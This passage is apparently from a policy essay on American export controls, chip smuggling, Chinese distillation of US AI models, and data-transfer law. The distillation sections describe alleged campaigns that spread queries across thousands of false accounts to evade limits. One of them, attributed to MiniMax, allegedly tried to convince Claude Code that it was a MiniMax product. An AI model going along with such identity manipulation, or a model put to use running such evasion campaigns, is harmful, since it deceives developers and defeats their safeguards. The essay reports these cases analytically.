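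The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement From Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the government's account of its investigation. Commerce opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials visited the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over and began a criminal investigation.

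*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a less flattering account from the New York Times. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed the Commerce agents and said that a senior Commerce official had given him permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet him, and the official told them to follow the rules strictly. Some officials still thought the contact might compromise the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. The Times mainly adds a reason for the handover that the government left out, so the two accounts don't flatly contradict each other.

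On December 8, 2026, prosecutors publicly connected Megaspeed to the Super Micro case. They added a defendant, Shuwei Shao, and alleged that the group had diverted servers partly "on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants. If the allegation is true, smuggling is much more likely to explain at least part of the gap.

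### Why smuggling is not theft

Nvidia and Super Micro were paid in these cases. The buyers lied to them about where the goods were going, but the companies lost no secrets and gave up only property they had agreed to sell. The injured party is the government, because the buyers evaded its restrictions on who may have the chips. Prosecutors have therefore charged the Super Micro defendants with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States.

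Getting goods by lying is close to theft in everyday speech, but the difference matters in practice because a change of trade policy can make an export legal, which it can't do for a burglary. The H200 chips in Operation Gatekeeper were contraband when Hsu shipped them. Since January 2026, American exporters have been able to apply for licences to sell the H200 to China, and officials review the applications case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains.

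Conspiring to break the export-control statute carries up to 20 years in prison, five more than economic espionage.

A privacy statute, a ban on transferring personal data or a duty to protect model weights would not have applied to any of the servers in these cases. The laws that do apply are export controls, which depend heavily on enforcement. The Trump administration says it has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. It has also asked Congress for 1,077 export-control positions in fiscal 2027, which Gerut says would double the workforce.

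### The rule on remote use

Until recently, a Chinese company could get much of the benefit of restricted chips without importing any. Companies headquartered in China already needed a licence to obtain such chips, even outside the country, according to guidance that Holland & Knight (2026) analyse. But a data centre in Malaysia, for example, could buy the chips and rent their computing power to a Chinese customer.

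The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that customers should not be able to get around the restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Export law treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking who will use the chips.

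"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. For a given chip, this is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold works out as

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

That is a low threshold for training a leading model. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, reported using 2,048 H800 chips to train its V3 model in 2024, and the H800 has about the same score as the H100. Data centres that pool their computing count as one, but a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers. This would be awkward for training one large model but workable for running many copies of a finished one.

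Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests the government expects to control foreign operators through their supply of new chips, which it can cut off even if it has trouble punishing a data centre in another country.

The rule also deals with ordinary smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, except for some sales to customers headquartered in the United States. This gives officials a chance to question a suspicious buyer before the chips leave, at the third step of a typical scheme, though they still have to notice that the buyer is lying.

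### Checking where a chip is

The proposed Chip Security Act would make it harder to lie about a chip's location after the sale. The version a House committee approved in March 2026 would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the bill becoming law. The mechanism would have to let officials verify whether anyone has diverted the chip. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), verification could involve inspections, statements from the companies involved or signals from the chip.

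Signals are the strictest option. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key, and the server measures how long the round trip takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so a chip whose reply arrives after *t* milliseconds is at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China.

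A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away than it is, but cannot make it look closer, because no signal travels faster than light. A dummy server without a working chip could not reply. The method works less well on a chip disconnected from the internet. Officials would learn that the chip had stopped replying, but not where it had gone, and by then it might already be in China.

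Nvidia objects to features of this kind. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that backdoors (hidden ways in) and kill switches (remote off-switches) would create security holes that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. Nvidia also has a commercial worry, since foreign customers may not want hardware that sends information to the US government. Days before Reber made his argument, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip.

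The bill's sponsors reply that the technology exists and that checking a chip's location does not require an off-switch. They have a point, because software that only reports a chip's location is much less useful to an attacker than software that can shut the chip down. But one sponsor, Representative Bill Foster, also suggested in 2025 preventing unlicensed chips from starting up, which is much closer to what Nvidia fears.

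Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that location checks are feasible ("yeah, of course we can do this"). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about Foster's account, and Foster says the company never put anything in writing.

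The bill might be weaker than either side assumes. Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department would choose which mechanism to require. It could settle for "periodic" inspections, which need not be unannounced. Given what prosecutors say Sun did before an inspection, this seems like a real weakness.

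By December 8, 2026, the bill was part of the House version of the annual defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The package would also ban the sale of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

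### How a distillation campaign works

In distillation, no object goes missing. The developer still has its model, and the rival never had a copy of it, only a large collection of questions and the model's answers.

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at programming. It writes, or has a model write, a great many programming problems and sends them to a stronger model, usually known as the teacher. It throws out bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works. It then trains its own model, the student, on what remains. If *x* is a question and *y* the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average of

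−log *p*(*y* | *x*),

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student would produce that answer to that question. As this number falls, the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did, including on similar questions that nobody asked the teacher.

A developer that distils its own model can also use the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which contain more information than a finished answer. Outsiders usually see only the text, so they need to ask more questions. They particularly want the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, because a student can learn more from a worked solution than from the result alone. This is why developers often hide the reasoning.

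Developers limit how much each account can use and block customers in China, so a rival has to spread its questions across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 came from about 24,000 accounts, or around 670 per account, which a keen programmer could easily reach. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google reported a separate campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

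### The September 2026 advisory

The NSA, CISA and the FBI made the most detailed official accusation in their joint advisory of September 8, 2026. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

In *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, Paganini (2026) reports that Moonshot allegedly redirected its questions to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. StepFun allegedly used automated systems to spread requests over pools of accounts. MiniMax allegedly tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, US agencies also accuse Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.

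The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy. This is a stronger claim than saying the campaigns took place, and it needs different evidence. An American developer's records can show who asked which questions, but not what a company in Beijing did with the answers. The agencies may have intelligence about that, but the public can't check it.

The volume doesn't settle the question either. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and 10 billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of that. But a small amount of good data can matter a lot late in training. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model and several smaller models distilled from it with about 800,000 examples. Distillation made the smaller models much better at mathematics. Billions of tokens from the best American models could therefore have helped considerably,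 though they would not have replaced the rest of the work.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made a similar accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his argument that abilities built this way may not hold up as developers get better at detecting distillation.

China rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the distillation claims a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", according to *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* (2026), a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to its own scientific strength. Neither reply addresses the alleged accounts or the dates.

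Critics in the West make a better argument. Distillation is common, even among American companies and researchers, and American developers face lawsuits from authors, artists and news organisations for training on their work without permission. It is awkward for a company to defend training on other people's writing while calling it theft when a rival trains on its model's answers.

The comparison is only partly right, because someone who reads a public web page usually hasn't lied to get access, whereas these campaigns allegedly relied on thousands of false accounts. But some American developers also trained on pirated books, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over them. Deception makes the Chinese campaigns worse than ordinary distillation, but whether anyone owns what they took is a separate question.

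### What law distillation breaks

No American court appears to have decided whether copying a competitor's model through its answers is illegal. Developers could try at least four kinds of law.

Developers' clearest legal claim is for breach of contract. Leading developers' terms forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell to companies in China. A copying campaign that uses false accounts breaks such terms many thousands of times. But breaking a contract is not a crime, and a contract binds only those who agreed to it. A company that bought access through a relay can say it never agreed. Courts may also refuse to enforce terms that give a company control over text it does not own. A federal judge in California dismissed contract claims by the social network X against a data-collection company in 2024, partly for that reason.

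The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main computer-crime statute, punishes access to a computer "without authorization". Developers can argue that a rival has no authorisation once they have blocked its country and closed its accounts. They can cite *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which an appeals court ruled against a company that kept collecting data after Facebook had blocked it and told it to stop. The defence would rely on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that people do not break this law merely by misusing information they are entitled to see. On that view, a paying customer who asks ordinary questions has authorised access, even if they break the developer's terms. The developer's case looks decent against a company that returned under false names after a ban, but rather weak against one that only broke the terms.

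Trade-secret claims are the hardest to predict. A developer would argue that its model's abilities and hidden reasoning are valuable secrets, and that the rival obtained them by misrepresentation, which the statute lists as an improper means. The best precedent is probably *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), which involved a company that offered life-insurance quotes online. Anyone could look up a quote, but the appeals court held that using a bot to take millions of them might still be misappropriation.

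The rival would answer that a developer can't keep secret what it sends to anyone with an account. Also, under the statute, reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made, is not an improper means. Distillation looks a lot like reverse engineering. The outcome may depend largely on whether a court thinks a customer with a false identity obtained the product fairly.

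Copyright probably helps least. American law protects only works with a human author, so a model's answers may not qualify, and many developers' terms give whatever rights there are to the customer. Developers' best precedent is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), in which a federal court in Delaware ruled against a company that had trained a research tool on a competitor's legal summaries, but those summaries were written by people. American developers also argue in their own cases that training is fair use, which needs no permission. A federal judge accepted that argument in 2025 for books that Anthropic had bought, and a Chinese defendant could quote the ruling.

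Calling distillation "theft" is therefore more a claim about how courts should treat it than a description of settled law. A bill in Congress to sanction foreign companies for copying models would avoid some of these problems, because the sanctions would not depend on winning these arguments in court.

Data law is little more useful against distillation than against chip smuggling. The answers used to copy a model are mostly code, mathematics and general text, so privacy law and bans on transferring personal data don't cover them. Export controls don't help either. The November rule removed the export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. That category wouldn't have covered distillation anyway, because distillation takes no weights.

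A duty on developers to detect such campaigns would be more relevant. The agencies suggest looking for accounts that run day and night or reach their limits as soon as they open, and secretly giving suspected accounts worse answers. Paganini notes that heavy legitimate users could trigger the same alarms, and checking every customer's identity would raise privacy questions.

### Whether an intelligence service is behind it

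Nobody has publicly shown that a foreign intelligence service directs the distillation campaigns, and the American agencies don't claim that one does. They wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and CyberScoop reports that the agencies believe leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice without directing it. The companies also have obvious commercial reasons to distil on their own.

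The chip cases look similar, with prosecutors describing brokers, front companies and customers who wanted to make money or needed computing power. Megaspeed is the possible exception, because of the allegation about its former chief executive, but the public charges concern smuggling and do not accuse anyone of working for Chinese intelligence. The Chinese security services may still benefit, because all six companies in the advisory have published the weights of some of their models, which anyone can download and use.

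## Laws that stop personal data from reaching foreign adversaries

Two American laws limit the transfer of personal data to countries such as China. The Justice Department's Data Security Program regulates many kinds of business deal that would give those countries access to Americans' data. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act applies only to data brokers. Both laws cover data that a company hands over willingly, usually for money.

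The program matters more to AI developers, because it affects whom they can hire, which suppliers they can use and whose investment they can accept. But its purpose is to protect their users' data, and it barely covers their models and chip designs.

### Who and what the Data Security Program covers

The program began with an executive order that President Biden signed in February 2024, and the main rule took effect on April 8, 2025. The rule's text, the Justice Department's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, names six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It limits the deals that Americans and American companies can make with those governments and with "covered persons". Four groups count as covered persons automatically:

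- foreign companies that have their main place of business in a country of concern, exist under its law, or are at least half government-owned
- foreign companies in which covered persons own at least half
- foreigners who work for a country of concern or for a covered company
- foreigners who live mainly in a country of concern

The Attorney General can also designate anyone, anywhere, who seems likely to act for a country of concern.

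The ownership test is broader than it looks, because once a company is covered, everything it owns counts in full. Suppose a resident of Shanghai owns 50% of a foreign company. That company wholly owns two others, which hold 20% and 30% of a fund in Singapore. The resident's economic share of the fund is only

50% × (20% + 30%) = 25%.

But all the companies in between are covered persons and together they own half the fund, so the fund is covered too. If the resident owned 49% of the company at the top, neither the companies nor the fund would be covered.

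For most kinds of data, the rule applies only above a certain volume.

| Kind of data | Volume that triggers the rule |
|---|---|
| Human genetic data | More than 100 people |
| Certain other biological data, such as large-scale protein analyses | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | More than 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | More than 1,000 devices |
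| Health data | More than 10,000 people |
| Financial data | More than 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a device number | More than 100,000 people |

The count covers everything that one American company gives one recipient over 12 months. Encrypting the data or removing people's names doesn't exempt it from the rule, since a buyer may still be able to identify those people.

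There is no minimum for "government-related data". The term means precise location data for listed sensitive sites, and any sensitive personal data that the seller markets as belonging to current or recent government employees or contractors.

A company couldn't sell a Chinese buyer even a dozen records that it advertised as belonging to soldiers, but AI and chip engineers get no such special treatment. The thresholds are also high for a group of their size. The company could sell the health records of 5,000 AI engineers without reaching the threshold of 10,000. A list that links engineers' names only to their home addresses, phone numbers and email addresses wouldn't count toward any threshold, however long it was.

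### Banned deals and restricted deals

The rule bans data brokerage outright, which includes selling data, licensing access to it and similar commercial deals when the recipient did not collect the data from the people concerned. The ban applies even to sellers that are not data brokers in the usual sense. For example, a developer could break it by knowingly putting a Chinese-owned social media app's tracking pixel (a small piece of code that reports on visitors) on the developer's website, if the pixel sent enough data. The rule also bans most deals that give covered persons access to large amounts of genetic and similar biological data.

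An American company can still sell data to a buyer in a country such as France, but the contract must forbid the buyer from reselling it to a covered person. The seller must report any suspected violation of that ban within 14 days of learning of it.

Vendor, employment and investment agreements that give a covered person access to enough data are "restricted". A company can go ahead with them if it meets security requirements written by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. According to the Justice Department's fact sheet on the rule, these include access controls, encryption, masking data and collecting less of it. *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026), by three lawyers at White & Case, explains that the safeguards are meant to stop covered persons from getting at the data. A company can therefore hire a programmer in Beijing, but generally only if the programmer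 can't see the data that made the job restricted.

Companies with restricted deals also need a written compliance programme, an annual independent audit and records that go back ten years. The audit examines those deals and the safeguards around them, but it need not examine how well the company protects anything else, such as its model weights.

Anderson and colleagues put the maximum civil penalty at $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. A company can face a civil penalty for a banned or restricted deal if it knew, or reasonably should have known, what it was doing. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

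### The law on data brokers

Congress passed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act in April 2024, and it took effect that June. It bars data brokers from selling or otherwise providing Americans' "personally identifiable sensitive data" to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to any entity that one of them controls. The FTC (2026), the consumer protection agency that enforces the act, set out its main terms in a letter to brokers.

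In some ways the act is stricter than the Data Security Program. It has no minimum volume, so selling one engineer's health record to a Chinese company would be illegal. Its list of sensitive data is longer and includes private communications and log-in details. A company also counts as foreign-controlled at 20% ownership instead of 50%, according to Inside Privacy's *Congress Passes Bill Prohibiting Sharing or Selling Americans' Sensitive Data*.

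But the act applies to far fewer companies because it covers only data brokers, which it defines as companies that provide data they did not collect directly from the people concerned. It also exempts companies whose product is something other than the sensitive data. An AI developer that collects chats from its own users would therefore not normally be a data broker. The legal scholar Swire (2024) found that several of the act's definitions were new and that some could be read in more than one way, so courts may interpret them in unexpected ways.

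The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, so the maximum total depends on how a court counts violations. For a sale of 10,000 people's records, it would be $53,088 if the court counted the sale as one violation and about $531 million if it counted each person's records as a separate violation.

### How the program would apply to an AI developer

A chatbot developer in California with 5 million American users might store their names, email addresses, internet addresses and device numbers along with their chats. If 2% of users have told the chatbot about their health and 1% have pasted in bank or credit card details, the developer holds linked identifiers for 5 million people, health data for 100,000 and financial data for 50,000, all well above the thresholds.

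The developer might argue that chats are "personal communications", which the rule exempts. That argument seems unlikely to work when a company gives a supplier access to millions of stored chats, but the rule has no example that settles the question. Even if the chats were exempt, the account records would trigger the rule.

The developer pays a freelancer in Chengdu to grade the chatbot's answers and gives them the chats and account details of 40,000 users. The freelancer is a covered person because they live in China, and the contract is a vendor agreement.

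The sample is also large enough, though this is less obvious. It has identifiers for 40,000 people, health data for about 800 and financial data for about 400, and each figure is below its own threshold. But when a dataset mixes several kinds of data, the lowest threshold among them applies to all of it. Here that is 10,000 people, and the sample has identifiers for 40,000. The contract is restricted, so the developer has to meet the CISA requirements before the freelancer starts.

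The developer could stay below the threshold by sending only 9,000 users' chats. It could also send a different 9,000 to each of ten freelancers, because the rule counts each recipient separately. Doing this to get around the rule would be illegal, but prosecutors would have to show that the developer had that purpose.

**An investor with Chinese owners.** A fund in Singapore pays $200 million for 8% of the developer and an observer seat on its board. The fund is a covered person because a company in Shenzhen owns 60% of it.

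The rule exempts passive investments, but only if the fund's stake is under 10%, it has no special influence over the business, and it invests through public markets or in certain other hands-off ways. The observer seat alone disqualifies this deal from the exemption. The deal is restricted even if the contract forbids the fund to see any user data, because an investor with influence might get access anyway. If the developer ignored the rule, the maximum civil penalty would be $400 million, twice the value of the deal.

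The Shenzhen company might instead invest through a fund it sets up in Delaware. An American company isn't automatically a covered person, even with Chinese owners. But the rule also counts indirect ownership and bans deals designed to evade it, so investing this way would be risky.

The developer employs an engineer who is a Chinese citizen, lives in San Jose, California, on a work visa, and can see the whole user database. The rule doesn't restrict her job, because it treats anyone in the United States as a "U.S. person", whatever their nationality. UW Research's *Covered Persons* quotes a Justice Department answer confirming that none of the automatic categories includes U.S. persons.

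This would be true even if she were secretly working for Chinese intelligence. The category for people who work for a country of concern includes only foreign persons, and she isn't one while she is in California. The Attorney General could designate her individually, but a designation takes effect when the department announces it publicly, so she would learn that she had been caught. Investigators would probably rather watch or arrest her.

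As a U.S. person, she would have to follow the rule herself. If she sold the user database to a Chinese agency, prosecutors could charge her under it. But the rule would not restrict her access to the database beforehand.

Changing one fact can change the answer.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The freelancer moves permanently from Chengdu to Singapore and works for no covered company | The rule no longer restricts the contract |
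| The developer hires a Singapore company that, without the developer's knowledge, uses staff in China | The rule does not restrict the contract |
| Chinese ownership of the fund falls from 60% to 40% | The fund is not automatically a covered person |
| The engineer moves to Shanghai and keeps her job | Her job becomes restricted |
| The developer sells the chats to a Chinese AI company | The rule bans the sale |

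It makes sense for the program to go by where people live, because a rule based on nationality would make suspects of all Chinese engineers in the United States, most of whom are no threat to their employers. But a rule based on residence misses the kind of insider who has appeared in court cases. Linwei Ding, whom a jury convicted of stealing Google's AI secrets, worked in California. So did Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, and Saudi Arabia isn't one of the program's countries of concern anyway.

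### Weights, chip designs and the case for a wider rule

The program doesn't cover chip designs because they don't relate to an individual. It usually doesn't cover model weights either. This rule wouldn't stop the developer from giving the freelancer in Chengdu a full copy of its best model with no safeguards, though the developer would still have to protect the users' chats.

Weights might count if a model has memorised personal data. Language models sometimes repeat parts of their training text, and one of the rule's examples covers this. The American subsidiary of a Chinese company trains a chatbot on a large amount of Americans' health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. The subsidiary knows, or should know, that users can get the chatbot to reveal the data. Selling the parent a subscription is therefore banned data brokerage, even though the contract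 never mentions the data. The same reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to handing over the weights, because the recipient could query the model without limits or filters.

It's unclear how much personal data a model would have to reveal for the rule to cover it. Suppose the developer trains its model on the chats of the 100,000 users who discussed their health, and testers manage to extract recognisable details about 500 of them (0.5%), far below the threshold of 10,000. On a stricter reading, all 100,000 would count, because testers never find everything that a model has memorised. But the chatbot in the rule's example can reveal "bulk" data, which suggests that only those 500 would count. If so, the rule would cover few models, especially since developers can remove personal details before training.

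Whether model weights count as personal data may not matter much for theft. The rule applies to sales and agreements, and a hacker who copies the weights has no agreement with the developer. If weights did count, the rule would limit whom the developer could sell them to or share them with, but it wouldn't require the developer to keep hackers out.

There is still an argument for adding model weights and chip designs to the program. Contractors, remote employees and investors can all get close to a company's technology without breaking in, and the program already has safeguards and audits for them. The Justice Department's *Data Security* describes the rules as "effectively export controls". The program also covers government-related data without a minimum volume, which shows that it could do the same for weights, where a thief needs only one copy.

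The department could not do this just by adding a category to its list of data, because the executive order covers only personal and government-related data. The president would have to issue a broader order, and the new rule would need an exception for models whose weights anyone can download.

Export controls have some advantages over the Data Security Program. The Commerce Department already controls chip technology and employs people who can judge which designs matter. Its controls can also apply when American technology moves from one foreign country to another, whereas the program mainly binds Americans.

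Export controls can apply even to the engineer in San Jose. In American arms-export law, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines a foreign person by immigration status, so someone in the United States on a work visa counts as foreign. For civilian technology, the Commerce Department can similarly treat showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in the United States as an export to China, although it has exempted such disclosures from some of its advanced-chip controls. These rules would not cover an insider with permanent residence either.

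Licata opposes giving the Data Security Program to the Commerce Department because Commerce is also responsible for promoting American industry, but accepts that weighing commercial interests may be appropriate for export controls.

Export control therefore seems better suited to weights and chip designs, though Commerce would first have to restore the category for model weights it removed in November 2026. Commerce could also borrow the program's rules on investors and contractors. Even then, export controls would mostly govern what companies share on purpose, and a duty to protect weights from thieves would require a different kind of law.

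China's data-export rules are broader than the American program in some respects. Under rules its internet regulator issued in March 2024, a company generally needs a government security assessment before exporting personal data on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal data on more than 10,000. This applies to exports to any country, while the American program restricts transfers to only six. Companies also need an assessment to export any amount of "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. Such data need not be about individuals, so China's data law can cover industrial and technical information that the American program leaves out. China separately requires export licences for a list of technologies, to which it added some AI techniques in 2020.

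### Enforcement so far

The Justice Department phased in its program. Until July 8, 2025, it did not prioritize civil cases against companies trying in good faith to comply, according to Orrick's *DOJ begins enforcement of its Data Security Program* (2025). The remaining requirements, including audits, have applied since October 6, 2025.

Accounts of enforcement since then differ. Anderson and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that "Enforcement is active", but named no cases brought by the Justice Department. Five days later, Licata called the program "largely inert" and urged the department to bring its first civil cases. Neither account is disinterested, because law firms benefit when clients worry about enforcement and Licata wants more money for a program he helped build.

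The other evidence mostly supports Licata. In May 2026, the newest guidance on the program's website was from September 2025. Licata also describes heavy staff losses in the division that runs the program.

The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes no money for the programme. The department had estimated it would need about $15 million a year. By comparison, Congress has authorised $150 million a year for the Treasury's programme on American investment abroad. Without staff, the department can't easily issue licences or answer companies' questions, let alone investigate them.

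Licata suggests starting with genetic data, then data brokerage, and leaving vendor, employment and investment agreements until there is more money. That order makes sense for protecting personal data, but the agreements that matter most to AI developers would come last. The program is also based on an executive order, which any president can withdraw, so Licata wants Congress to write it into law.

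An unenforced rule can still have some effect. Licata says companies are spending heavily to comply, and some may have dropped Chinese suppliers without telling anyone. Companies also risk private lawsuits. The rule doesn't let individuals sue, but lawyers have used it in suits under federal wiretap law. That law generally allows someone to intercept a communication if one party agrees, unless the purpose was to commit a crime or other legal wrong. The plaintiffs argue that sending data to Chinese-linked companies in breach of the rule was such a wrong.

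In June 2026, a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss one of these cases, *Baker v. Index Exchange*. The ruling only lets the case continue, but it gives companies a reason to take the rule seriously while the government does little to enforce it.

In February 2026, the FTC sent letters to 13 data brokers, telling them to review their practices and reminding them of the penalties for breaking the law. The letters did not accuse any recipient of breaking it. The FTC said some of the brokers had offered information on whether people were members of the armed forces. Researchers at Duke University had exposed this trade in 2023.

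California requires data brokers to report whether they sell data to or share it with "foreign actors", and these reports are the best public clue to how much data still reaches foreign adversaries. "Foreign actors" are the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and any organisation based in those countries or set up under their laws. *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, found that 33 brokers had reported selling to or sharing data with foreign actors in 2025. Five of them said they collected precise location data.

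Within two days, seven of the brokers told EPIC that their filings were wrong and that they had no such dealings. Of the remaining 26, three reported collecting precise location data. Licata still cited the original 33 in August.

Even the 26 may not have broken federal law. The filings list what each broker collects and what kinds of customer it has, but not which data it sold to whom. A broker that holds location data might have sold a Chinese bank only a list of business contacts. EPIC also points out that some brokers may have sold data to foreign actors and reported that they hadn't. The Justice Department and the FTC could both investigate, starting with the 26.

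## Whether privacy law makes employees harder to recruit

Bans on selling personal data don't cover chip designs or model weights, but they might protect them indirectly. A foreign service that wants to recruit an engineer needs to know something about the engineer first, and privacy law might leave it less to find. This argument has four premises:

1. Spies use personal data to decide whom to approach and how.
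2. They buy or steal much of that data from companies and governments.
3. Privacy law would reduce the supply.
4. With less data, fewer approaches would succeed.

The first two premises have good evidence for soldiers and officials but little for technology staff. The third depends on the kind of privacy law, and the fourth is mostly guesswork.

### What spies can steal or buy

In 2015 the US government discovered that Chinese state-backed hackers had broken into its Office of Personnel Management, which kept the files on federal staff. They took the records of more than 20 million employees, clearance-holders and applicants, along with their spouses and partners, according to *Data-Broke*, a summer 2025 essay in *American Affairs*. Many of the files were security-clearance forms, which ask about debts, drug use, mental health and foreign contacts, and the answers would be very useful to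 a foreign recruiter. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA and the NSA, said "There's no fixing it", because the data would stay useful until the people in it grew old.

The theft shows that China wanted this kind of data and could get it. Former officials told the magazine Foreign Policy in 2020 that China had used stolen data to identify CIA officers in Africa and Europe, but identifying officers is different from recruiting them. Attorney General William Barr blamed China that year for three more thefts, from the hotel chain Marriott, the health insurer Anthem and the credit bureau Equifax. Someone who held all four collections could look up a person's job history, hotel stays, insurance details and finances.

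Buying data is easier than stealing it. In 2023, researchers at Duke University posed as foreign customers and asked American data brokers for records on military personnel. Licata reports that they paid 12 to 32 cents per record for data on nearly 30,000 service members, less than $10,000 in total. The records included home addresses, health conditions, finances and religion, and the researchers could pick out people who lived near a particular base. They broke no law, and their study shows that a foreign service could have bought the same data at the time, though not that one did.

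In April 2026 the US military command for the Middle East confirmed that it had received several reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch American personnel in the Persian Gulf. This is official evidence that hostile states use commercial data to find people, but not that they use it to recruit them.

Brokers often remove names from location data, but people can still be identified from what remains. In 2019 the New York Times examined a file of more than 50 billion location points from the phones of 12 million Americans. Even without names, reporters could follow a senior defence official from the Pentagon to his home. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated the same year that 15 demographic facts, such as birth date and postcode, would be enough to identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. A 2021 study of 3.5 million people found that 91.2% of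 them could be singled out by just four of the apps on their phones.

It takes few facts to identify someone. If each yes-or-no fact splits a group in half, and the facts are unrelated, *k* facts can tell apart 2^*k* people. The United States has about 340 million people, so 29 such facts would be enough, because 2^29 is about 537 million. A spy who already knows that the target is one of 3,000 people at a particular AI company needs only 12. A birthday alone narrows the group more than eight such facts would.

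### Evidence about technology staff

The personnel-file theft and the Duke purchase involved data on officials and soldiers. The re-identification studies cover the general public, including engineers, but they measure how easily someone could identify a person, not whether spies do so. Neither Licata nor the American Affairs essay gives an example of a foreign service using bought data to recruit someone at a technology company.

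Companies such as ZoomInfo sell business contacts, mainly to help sales teams find buyers. Customers can search the contacts by employer and job title, so a foreign intelligence service could use them to find chip designers.

But most of the evidence on how spies find technology staff involves information that people publish themselves. In October 2023 the head of MI5 said Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online, often through professional networking sites such as LinkedIn. A LinkedIn page is free to view and typically gives someone's employer, skills and career history. Most people on the site want strangers to find them.

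The woman who approached a Google engineer at a gym could have learned about his home town from a data broker, a public profile or a colleague. Nobody has said publicly which source she used, and the approach failed.

Other insiders in the chip and AI cases seem to have acted for money, a better job or an old colleague. The former Samsung manager, for example, had taken a job at CXMT. A rival that wants to hire an engineer needs to know what the engineer does, and perhaps what they earn, but has little use for their medical records. Blackmail does depend on private information. Published cases of blackmail against AI staff are hard to find, but victims have strong reasons to keep quiet, so this is only weak evidence that it's rare.

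### Choosing buyers or limiting collection

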